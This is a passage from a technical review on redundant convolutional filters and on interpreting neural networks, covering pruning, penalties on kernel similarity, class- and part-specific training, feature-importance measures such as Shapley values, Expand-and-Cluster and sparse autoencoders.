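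The pilot used one random seed, so the small gain in accuracy could easily be chance, but the reduction in overlap was large and did not reduce accuracy in that run. The researchers did not repeat the removal experiments on the new network. Doing so would show whether a filter's correlation with the output better predicts the damage from removing it when fewer other filters can replace it.

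## Training or pruning networks to have fewer or less similar filters

If overlapping filters make a network hard to interpret, engineers can try to build one with fewer of them. Researchers have removed filters, penalized similar ones, and assigned each filter to a class or an object part during training. Many mainly wanted accuracy or smaller networks, and few checked whether the resulting filters were easier to interpret.

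### Removing filters

The simplest approach is to start with few filters, as in the polycrystal networks, which had three. But small layers can still be redundant. In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) trained a network with two convolutional layers of 32 filters on CIFAR-10. It reached only 58.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.5 per cent for the much larger VGG-16, so it had clearly missed a lot of useful information. Yet the outputs of many filters were strongly correlated, and most filters in the second layer contributed less than 1 percentage point of accuracy each. Prakash and colleagues attribute this redundancy to the training method, since the network had no capacity to spare.

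The alternative is to train a wide network and then prune it. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, score each filter by its classification accuracy reduction, or CAR:

CAR(i, L) = Acc(N) − Acc(N without filter i of layer L),

where Acc(N) is the accuracy of the network N. Their algorithm removes the filter with the lowest score, recalculates all the scores and repeats. The recalculation matters when two filters are copies, because the second copy's score rises once the first is gone.

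They pruned 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57 to 54 per cent. To see what they had removed, they found the nine image patches that activated each filter most strongly and grouped similar-looking filters by hand. The algorithm tended to keep at least one filter from each group. Of the first 20 filters it removed, 14 were colour filters.

Keeping at least one filter from each group is weaker evidence than it seems, because random pruning would usually do the same. With 256 filters in 30 groups, the average group has eight or nine, and randomly removing 40 per cent of the filters would eliminate a given group of eight less than once in 1,000 tries. The more informative result is in the journal version, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*. The algorithm removed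 none of the eight filters for diagonal patterns and none of the six for the opposite diagonal, which would be very unlikely by chance. So the scores pick out particular filters, but the pruned layer still had eight similar-looking diagonal filters. These may differ in ways that the patches don't show. Abbasi-Asl and Yu did not measure how well the remaining filters could reproduce one another's outputs.

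At 54 per cent accuracy, retraining increased the number of filters the algorithm could remove from this layer from 67 to 103. During retraining, the researchers kept the pruned layer's kernels fixed and changed the earlier layers only slowly, so an engineer who had already described that layer's filters could probably keep most of the descriptions. The 3-point average loss in accuracy was uneven, and about half of the 1,000 image categories lost more than 3 points.

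### Penalizing similar kernels

Another approach keeps the number of filters and tries to make them differ. The usual penalty treats each filter's kernel as a list of numbers and scales it to length 1. If these lists are the rows of a matrix Ŵ, then ŴŴᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of kernels, with ones on the diagonal. Training then minimizes

L = L_task + λ Σ |ŴŴᵀ − I|,

where L_task is the ordinary training error, I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all entries and layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the kernels in each layer are orthogonal. The duplicate kernels [1, −1] and [2, −2] have a cosine similarity of 1, so each pair of this kind adds 2λ to the loss, one λ for each order.

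Prakash and colleagues found that this penalty hardly improved accuracy. They instead used the same matrix to choose filters to replace:

1. Train the whole network for 20 passes through the data.
2. Average each filter's row of |ŴŴᵀ − I| to measure its overlap with the others, and temporarily remove the 30 per cent of filters with the most overlap.
3. Train the remaining network for 10 passes.
4. Restore the removed filters with new kernels, orthogonal to their old ones and to those of the other filters, and repeat. The usual number of rounds is three.

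The method is called RePr, for re-initializing and pruning. The table gives test accuracy for a network with three layers of 32 filters. Distillation means training the network to imitate a larger one.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1% | 47.2% |
| With the penalty | 72.8% | 48.3% |
| Distillation | 74.8% | 56.5% |
| RePr | 76.4% | 58.2% |

RePr also helped larger networks, though usually by less. On ImageNet, it reduced ResNet-50's error from 23.7 to 22.4 per cent.

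RePr lowered the total overlap between kernels, while distillation raised both accuracy and overlap, so better accuracy is not evidence of less redundancy. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the filters became easier to interpret. They found that removing filters with more overlap tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of 0.58, which is much stronger than the relationships Safaai and colleagues found in larger networks.

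### Orthogonal kernels with similar outputs

Orthogonal kernels can have similar outputs, as in the earlier example of [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The penalty for this pair is zero, although their feature maps for the two-row toy image have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The penalty applies fully to the kernels [1, −1] and [−1, 1], whose cosine similarity is −1, but after the ReLU their feature maps are never both nonzero in the same place and so have a cosine similarity of 0.

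Belmekki and colleagues derived the reason. For a one-dimensional input X with zeros added at both ends, the inner product of two feature maps before the ReLU is

⟨F₁, F₂⟩ = ‖X‖² ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ + Σ_{n≠0} (K₁ ⋆ K₂)[n] · (X ⋆ X)[n].

Here F₁ and F₂ are the feature maps, K₁ and K₂ are the kernels, and (K₁ ⋆ K₂)[n] is the inner product of the kernels after shifting one by n places. The last factor is the inner product of the input with a shifted copy of itself. If the kernels are orthogonal, the first term is zero, but the other terms may not be. For the toy image's top row, 5 2 2 4, the first term is 49 × 0 = 0. Shifting one kernel by one place lines up the two ones, so the kernels' inner product becomes 1. The input's inner product with its shifted copy is 5 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 22, so the feature maps' inner product is 22. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so these extra terms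 can be large.

In simulations by Belmekki and colleagues, making kernels more orthogonal reduced the similarity of feature maps in 61 to 92 per cent of runs, depending on the kernel size and the optimizer. In the other runs, similarity rose.

They proposed penalizing every shift instead:

L_CS = Σₙ (K₁ ⋆ K₂)[n]²,

summed over all pairs of filters and input channels. Minimizing this in simulations reduced the feature maps' inner product by nearly 100 per cent. A small network with 64 filters per layer then improved from 74.7 to 79.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the researchers minimized L_CS for 500 steps before training. This was better than an ordinary network with twice as many filters per layer, which reached 76.9 per cent. Using L_CS as a penalty during training gave a smaller gain, to 77.2 per cent.

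This measure of success can improve without the filters becoming less redundant. If K₁ = (a, b) and K₂ = (c, d), the terms inside L_CS are ad, ac + bd and bc, which are all zero only if one kernel is (0, 0). The same is true of longer kernels, so training can reduce L_CS by shrinking them. Dividing both kernels by ten reduces the feature maps' inner product by 99 per cent but leaves their correlation unchanged, so neither filter is less redundant. Belmekki and colleagues did not adjust their similarity measure for the size of the outputs, so it is unclear how much redundancy they removed.

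Shrinking could also explain some of the gain in accuracy. The networks used batch normalization, which cancels the effect of a kernel's size, but smaller kernels change proportionally more at each training step. A ResNet18 trained with a learning rate of only 0.001 gained about 20 points, which is consistent with this explanation. Belmekki and colleagues did not test interpretability either.

A penalty on correlations between outputs avoids these difficulties, and it did not reduce accuracy in the pilot by Safaai and colleagues. For correlation curves, the penalty should apply to the pooled features. If those features were uncorrelated and the readout were linear, a filter's score would not depend on the other filters' weights, so its sign would match the sign of the filter's own weight. The filters' roles still might not be unique. If F₁ and F₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance,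 then F₁ + F₂ and F₁ − F₂ are also uncorrelated, so two training runs could produce different sets of features.

### Assigning filters to classes

Researchers can also choose the kind of role a filter has during training. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives every combination of filter and class a gate between 0 and 1. In some passes through the data, the network multiplies each filter's output by its gate for the image's true class. In those passes, a filter whose gate for planes is 0 contributes nothing when the image shows a plane, so the network has to recognize planes using other filters.

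Training adjusts the gates along with the kernels. The loss is

L = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ CE(y, ŷ_G) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g),

where CE is the usual classification error, y is the true class, ŷ is the ordinary prediction and ŷ_G is the prediction with the gates in place. The last term penalizes the gates if their total exceeds a limit g, which pushes most of them towards 0. Each filter must keep at least one gate fully open. The gates partly give away the answer, because they depend on the true class, so the ordinary passes are needed to make the network work without them. After training, the researchers discard the gates.

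The method had little effect on accuracy. With it, a ResNet20 scored 91.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7 per cent after standard training, and a ResNet18 scored 67.8 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 69.8 per cent. The filters also became more informative about single classes. On CIFAR-10, the average mutual information between a filter's pooled feature and its best class rose from 0.11 to 0.16.

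Liang and colleagues then removed the filters assigned to planes, and the network could no longer recognize planes. A standard network still recognized planes after losing the 10 per cent of its filters that responded most strongly to them. This is direct evidence that assigning filters to a class can make them necessary for recognizing that class.

Much of the redundancy remained among filters for the same class. Each CIFAR-10 class typically had about six dedicated filters. In networks with fixed gates, kernels for different classes were about half as similar as after standard training, but kernels for the same class remained highly similar. An engineer could therefore tell what a group of six filters does, but not what each one contributes.

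### Assigning filters to object parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make each filter respond to one part of an object, such as a bird's head, without labelling the parts. They first assigned each filter to the category that produced its strongest response. For each image, the network found the position where the filter's output was strongest and applied a mask that weakened responses far from that position.

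An additional loss compares the filter's feature maps with a set of templates. Each positive template has a single peak, with one template for every possible position, and a negative template represents no response. The loss is

Loss_f = −MI(X; T),

where MI(X; T) is the mutual information between the filter's feature maps X and the templates T. It is low when images from the filter's category produce one compact peak and other images produce almost no response.

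The researchers scored each filter by how often the region where it responded most strongly overlapped the same labelled part. In networks trained on one animal category at a time, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16. The loss directly rewards compact responses, which probably makes high scores easier to achieve. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7 to 95.4 per cent on these tasks, but rose from 89.7 to 91.6 per cent when it had to distinguish six animals.

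The loss does not compare filters with one another. Many filters came to respond to heads, so several could each be easy to describe and still have nearly the same function. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this overlap.

Neither method applies directly to a network that predicts stress, because the samples have no classes or object parts. An engineer could add gates that depend on strain, so that the readout used some filters only before yield and others only after it. But the gates would impose this division, so the correlation curves would no longer be evidence that the network had learned it on its own.

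### Is a pruned network easier to interpret?

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered whether pruning makes filters easier to interpret by removing clutter, makes them harder to interpret by forcing the remaining weights to combine concepts, or makes no difference. They repeatedly removed 20 per cent of the weights in a ResNet-50, reset the others to values from early in training, and retrained. This left all the filters in place, with fewer connections.

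Frankle and Bau then tested whether pruning made filters easier or harder to describe. They counted how many of 2,048 filters matched a labelled visual concept, using the same kind of test that had identified the airplane filter. The count barely changed until fewer than about 17 per cent of the weights remained, which was also when accuracy began to fall. They point out that removing whole filters, rather than individual weights, might have a different effect.

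von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, included whole-filter pruning in tests on GoogLeNet. Across their pruned networks, the correlation between the amount of pruning and an automated interpretability score was only 0.092. The score measures how easily the images that strongly excite a filter can be told from those that don't. Even networks with 0.1 per cent accuracy could score highly, since a filter may respond consistently to a colour in a network that cannot classify anything. This score is therefore a poor test of whether pruning makes a network's decisions clearer.

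Two studies found that the benefits of pruning depend on how much of the network is removed. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, report "sweet spots" at which sparse networks were more interpretable and closer to human perception. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) also reports benefits from moderate pruning. Heavy pruning, however, merged dissimilar visual patterns even when the network remained accurate, so accuracy alone is not a safe guide to how far to prune.

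The effects of retraining can also be mistaken for effects of pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared pruned vision transformers, a different kind of image network, with a copy that was retrained in the same way but not pruned. One measure was how well important units in the last block separated a class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.853 in the original network to 0.791 after 70 per cent of the weights were removed and the network was retrained. Retraining alone lowered it to 0.773, so pruning need not have caused the drop.

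In the same study, a circuit was the smallest set of units that could reproduce the network's decisions about one class. This circuit contained 15.0 per cent of the units in the original network and 15.8 per cent in the pruned one. Pruning therefore did not make the decisions simpler, although the remaining weights split more cleanly into separate groups.

The most encouraging result for filter pruning comes from brain imaging. Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025), in *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, used AlexNet's features to predict activity at many points in the brains of six people watching films. They pruned filters with CAR while keeping the predictions about as accurate. To describe each point, they found the ten photographs with the highest predicted response. These photographs were more similar with the pruned network in eight of nine brain areas,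 where the average correlation between their features was 0.04 to 0.07 higher.

Randomly removing the same number of filters lowered this similarity by 4 to 8 per cent in early visual areas, so the choice of filters mattered there. It made no difference in later areas. The study supports pruning for getting more consistent descriptions of brain responses, but it didn't test whether individual filters had clearer roles.

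### Sparse weights from the start

Zhang suggests that pruning a trained network comes too late to reorganize its computation, while training with sparse weights might organize it differently. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Circuits for simple tasks had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing a quotation with the right kind of mark had 12 nodes and nine connections.

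*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain many of the remaining weights individually, unlike those in ordinary models. But the method requires much more computation, and making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its abilities. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. A network for predicting stress can be far smaller than that, so the limit may matter less to a materials engineer than to a developer of language models.

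The evidence for convolutional networks is more mixed. In an experiment Zhang cites, training them to have modular weights made the circuits for each class smaller but did not make the modules more specialized for particular classes.

### Explaining a different network

With all these methods, explaining the pruned or retrained network may not help an engineer who wants to know why the original failed. After Frankle and Bau removed 89 per cent of a network's weights, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable filters were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those matched the same concept as before. Only about 56 per cent of the original descriptions therefore still applied, although the network's accuracy had hardly fallen. Merging exact duplicates avoids this problem because it leaves every prediction unchanged.

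Many researchers are interested in the original network only as a way to understand something else. Kamali and colleagues wanted to understand the brain, and Jones and colleagues wanted to understand metal. If a simpler network predicts the data equally well, it is better to study that one, since there is less to explain and no reason to trust the larger network more. I think these are good reasons to study the simpler network, but equal accuracy doesn't make its explanation correct.

 

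In the brain study, the original and pruned networks predicted brain activity about equally well. But depending on the brain area, only 41 to 81 per cent of the 50 photographs with the highest predicted responses were the same for both networks. An engineer who relies on a simpler network should therefore train several and check which features recur.

Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and ordinary networks directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps at each layer to translate between their activations. The training penalized the sparse model when swapping activations changed the ordinary model's predictions. They describe their results as preliminary.

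The researchers also studied a sparse model that judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes on long lists, although this doesn't prove that they count brackets in the same way.

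## Analysing groups of filters instead of single ones

An engineer can also leave a trained network unchanged and either divide the credit for a prediction differently among its filters or score groups and combinations of filters instead of single ones.

### Sharing credit between copies

In the earlier network, F₁ and F₂ are copies, F₃ is independent of them, and all three have a variance of 1. The prediction is F₁ + F₃, so half its variance comes from the signal that the copies share and half from F₃. Each filter has a correlation of 0.71 with the prediction, so its squared correlation is 0.5. If the filter outputs were uncorrelated, the squared correlations would be shares of the prediction's variance and would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.5 because the half that the copies share is counted twice.

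Statisticians often measure a feature's importance with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which means dropping the feature, fitting a new model to the remaining ones and recording how much less the new model explains. Dropping one of the two copies and refitting the readout doesn't reduce what the network explains, because the other copy can take over its weight. Each copy therefore has a LOCO importance of zero, even though deleting both would halve what the network explains.

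The Shapley value averages a filter's contribution over every order of adding the filters. Here the engineer refits the readout after each addition and takes the increase in explained variance as the added filter's contribution. Whichever copy is added first contributes 0.5, and the other contributes nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

| Measure | First copy | Second copy | Independent filter | Sum |
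|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss after dropping and refitting | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) sets out this version of the Shapley value, which is never negative and also detects suppressors. In the earlier example, F₁ = s + d, F₂ = d, the prediction is F₁ − F₂ = s, and d has twice the standard deviation of s. F₂ is uncorrelated with the prediction but has a Shapley value of 0.4.

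### Why partial correlation fails for copies

Partial correlation may look like a simpler way to remove the overlap. For F₁, the engineer uses two linear regressions to predict F₁ and the network's output from the other filters, then correlates the residuals.

If the readout is linear, the unexplained part of the output is F₁'s weight multiplied by the unexplained part of F₁. The partial correlation is therefore 1 for any positive weight and −1 for any negative one. This gives the right sign for the toy network's second filter, whose weight is −2, but doesn't measure how much either filter matters. If F₁ is an exact copy of another filter, the regression leaves nothing unexplained, so the partial correlation is undefined (0/0).

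Other values arise when something besides the filters affects the outcome, for example if the engineer uses the true stress instead of the predicted one. The partial correlation is then

r = wg / √(w²g² + σ²),

where w is the filter's weight, g is the standard deviation of its unexplained part and σ is that of the other influences. Suppose w = 1, σ = 0.1, and the filter has one near-copy. If the two filters have a correlation of 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.97. It falls to 0.82 if they have a correlation of 0.99, and to 0.14 at 0.9999, although the weight never changes.

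Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, note this fall towards zero and call singling out one of several perfect copies an "impossible inferential task". They propose calculating what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the others. But this requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur together, and their simulations show that the adjusted value can be hard to estimate accurately.

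### Should an unused copy get credit?

The Shapley value gives each copy 0.25 even if the readout ignores one of them. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider this a fault. They also object that a feature the model uses can look unimportant if it has many copies, because its credit shrinks in proportion to the number of copies. The Shapley value also averages over models built on every subset of the features, and most of these models predict badly. They recommend dividing the LOCO score by g², which in a linear model gives the squared weight. For exact copies, this ratio is again zero divided by zero.

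*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) makes the most recent proposal, which is to select the features needed for the prediction and then divide the credit in proportion to what each adds to the others. In one of its examples, a feature with a weight of 0.001 has a correlation of 0.9 with a feature whose weight is 1. The low-weight feature has a Shapley value of 0.20, while the proportional rule gives it 0.0000005.

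If two near-copies of a filter have readout weights of 3 and 1, the proportional rule gives the first nine times as much credit as the second. As an earlier section showed, this split may result only from the random starting weights, so the scores could change in the next training run even if the network computes the same thing.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right measure depends on the purpose. Someone shrinking a model should treat shared information as redundant, as LOCO does, while someone looking for the measurements that carry a signal can reasonably credit all of them. For the second purpose, they convert the features into uncorrelated ones, score those and pass the scores back to the original features. For linear models with normally distributed features, this reduces to a classical formula, which also gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5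 in the three-filter example.

### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to every filter before the final layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They used accuracy instead of explained variance, fixed each missing filter's output at its average, and did not refit anything.

Averaging over all orders of 17,216 filters is impossible, so they sampled random orders. They stopped removing filters in a given order once accuracy fell below 20 per cent, and continued sampling only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. For a polycrystal network with three filters, an exact calculation needs only eight evaluations.

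Here Shapley values were a good guide to which filters the network needed. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by a gradient-based score instead, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

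They are a less reliable guide to roles when filters overlap. Because Ghorbani and Zou left the other weights unchanged, a filter's score depends on how training split the work. Here are the scores that their procedure would give in the three-filter network, with explained variance as the measure of performance:

| Readout weights | First copy | Second copy | Both copies | Independent filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
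| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, −2, 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three readouts make identical predictions, and only the pair's total stays the same across them. The refitted measures also give the same result for the pair. Together the two copies explain half the variance, dropping both reduces the explained variance by that amount, and their Shapley values add up to half. An engineer who scores the copies as one group doesn't have to decide how to divide the credit between them, but does have to find the groups.

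### Finding the filters that recur

Correlating pooled features is enough to find close duplicates. In deeper layers, where reproducing one filter often takes many others together, the boundaries between groups are less clear. Safaai and colleagues still found some structure when they linked filters by how much their outputs overlapped. At every depth, these links divided the filters into clusters more clearly than links based on the extra information that pairs of filters carried about the margin.

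Expand-and-Cluster, the procedure of Martinelli and colleagues, finds groups by comparing several networks. Its aim is to recover the smallest network that computes the same function as a given one, the teacher. The steps are:

1. Record the teacher's outputs for many inputs, then briefly train students of increasing width to find one wide enough to imitate it with almost no error.
2. Train several students of that width, typically 10 to 20, until their errors are as small as possible.
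3. Collect the first-layer units of all the students and cluster them by their weights. For ReLU units, compare only the directions of the weights, since their size is arbitrary.
4. Discard clusters that are too small, for example those with fewer than half as many members as there are students, and clusters whose members point in different directions.
5. Replace each remaining cluster with one unit, taken from the student with the lowest error. If that student has several copies, add up their readout weights.
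6. For a deeper network, fix the recovered layer, train new students on the layers above it and repeat. Finally, fine-tune the whole network.

The procedure relies on the difference described earlier, that units copied from the teacher recur across students and spare units do not.

Martinelli and colleagues tested this on 150 small artificial teachers, many of them deliberately difficult. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 teachers, 111 of them with exactly the right number of units. For a teacher with 256 units trained on handwritten digits, they recovered about 258 units. The method was much less precise for a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, where it found about 123 units instead of 64. Standard pruning methods, given a similar amount of computation, did not reach both the right size and a low error on the digits.

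With ReLU, the method also cannot determine the sign of a unit's weights. A linear correction elsewhere in the network can compensate for swapping the kernel [1, −1] with [−1, 1]. An engineer would learn that the network needs an edge detector, but not whether it responds to falls or rises in brightness.

The only convolutional test was preliminary and used a network with two convolutional layers of 16 filters. The recovered filters aligned well with the teacher's. Larger networks are difficult because the students must reach extremely low errors. Some dense students in the digit experiments trained for up to 25,000 passes through the data. Networks with skip connections also require further theory.

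A three-filter polycrystal network is well within this size range, and it can label as many new grain maps as its students need without further simulations. But Martinelli and colleagues did not test graph filters or recurrent readouts. The comparison of ten training runs suggested earlier would take fewer resources. However, those networks would not compute exactly the same function, so the filters they share might not be necessary.

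### Rotated and mirrored families

Some similar filters are not redundant and cannot be merged, because each detects something the others miss. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has ten curve detectors that respond to the same shape in different orientations. Other families of filters detect mirror images, such as dog heads facing left and right, or the same feature in different colours or sizes.

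The connections between layers follow the same patterns, with the weights rotating as the detector's orientation changes from one member of a family to the next. A later filter can combine the whole family to respond to a feature in any orientation, as a circle detector does with curves. Olah and his co-authors compare such a family to the same function repeated throughout a computer program. Someone who understands one filter can describe the whole family by noting how the others differ from it.

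Researchers can test whether filters form a family by rotating or reflecting an image that excites one member and checking that the expected member responds instead. Finding the families takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues warn that a description of a family can be incomplete, because some members may be missing and others may be connected slightly differently. As a further check, they trained a network in which half the filters had 16 rotated versions by design. It developed counterparts of several of the natural families, including the curve detectors, although its accuracy was very poor.

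Families can also explain why two filters have the same correlation curve. If mirroring a polycrystal about the loading axis doesn't change its average stress, and every grain map is as likely as its mirror image, then two mirrored filters in an accurate network should have almost the same curve. Their pooled features can still differ for any one sample, so merging the filters because of their curves would lose information about direction.

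### Decomposing a layer

The toy network's two filters are such a mirrored pair. Their sum, F₁ + F₂, measures the total strength of the vertical edges in the image, while their difference, F₁ − F₂, is the net fall in brightness, as before. The readout is

4F₁ − 2F₂ + 1 = (F₁ + F₂) + 3(F₁ − F₂) + 1.

Describing the same network in terms of two combinations of filters instead of two single filters removes the negative weight and shows that the prediction depends on both total edge strength and net fall.

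Singular value decomposition finds combinations like these automatically. Put the kernels of a layer into a matrix W, one per row, and write

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are input patterns, the diagonal matrix Σ gives each pattern's strength, and the columns of U show how much each filter uses each pattern. For the kernels [1, −1], [−1, 1] and [2, −2], only one pattern has a strength above zero, √12, or about 3.46. That pattern is proportional to (1, −1), and the filters use it in the proportions 1, −1 and 2. The decomposition shows that all three kernels measure the same difference between pixels.

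It does not show what happens after the ReLU, where the first and third filters are copies of each other but the second responds to different images. The patterns are also not always unique. The kernels [1, 0] and [0, 1] have equal strengths, so the patterns could be the left and right pixels, or the sum and difference of the two pixels.

Decomposing the pooled features is often more useful, since the readout uses them. Principal component analysis replaces them with uncorrelated combinations. If the readout is linear, the squared correlations between these components and the output add up to 1, so no part of the output's variance is counted twice. In the toy network, the squared correlations are 0.89 and 0.43 for the two filters, but 0.72 and 0.28 for the two components. The first component, about 0.76F₁ + 0.65F₂, is close to total edge strength, and the second, about 0.65F₁ − 0.76F₂, is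 close to net fall.

The second component contains only 7 per cent of the variance of the pooled features but accounts for 28 per cent of the variance of the prediction. An engineer who kept only the largest components could easily discard one that the readout depends on. With many filters, a component may also mix dozens of them and be harder to describe than any single filter.

### Sparse dictionaries

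A layer may also represent more features than it has filters, if only a few of them appear in any one input. Each filter then takes part in several features, and no set of uncorrelated components can separate them all. Researchers try to recover the features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a layer's outputs x as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the standard design:

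z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z.

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary feature, and the entries of z are the features' activations. Training minimizes the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, so that most of them are zero for any one input. Some newer designs instead keep only the k strongest activations.

*IRIS* (2026) applies this method to vision transformers to examine how many of their features are selective for the orientation of striped patterns. Individual units mix orientation with other properties, so the study trains a separate dictionary of 2,048 features for every block of every model and counts the selective features in each dictionary. Keeping the dictionary size and training settings fixed makes the counts comparable between models. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) emphasizes that the researcher chooses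 the dictionary's size, which is separate from the unknown number of features in the network. The survey also points out that further tests are needed to show whether an active dictionary feature corresponds to a feature of the network.

Dictionaries also have inactive features, called dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they stay inactive because they receive no gradient, as inactive filters do. Remedies include resetting dead features periodically and training them to reconstruct what the active features miss. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used the second remedy in dictionaries for a weather-forecasting network and found that it took much longer to work when fewer features could be active at once.

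Duplicates can also reappear among dictionary features. If two features are identical, every way of splitting the same total activation between them gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so training does not favour any one split. The same is true of copies of a filter under an L1 penalty. If only the k strongest activations are kept, using both copies on the same input wastes one of the k places, but one copy could still handle some inputs and the other copy the rest.

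A dictionary also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this limit applies to any method based only on reconstruction. For example, if small grains in a set of polycrystals always came with a particular alignment, one dictionary feature could stand for both.

The features a dictionary learns can also depend on chance. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports its main finding in its title. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites that paper and work by Fel and colleagues, also from 2025, on more stable dictionaries for large vision models. An engineer who uses a dictionary should therefore train several from different starting weights, discard the features that never activate, merge those whose columns point in nearly the same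 direction, and rely mainly on the ones that recur.
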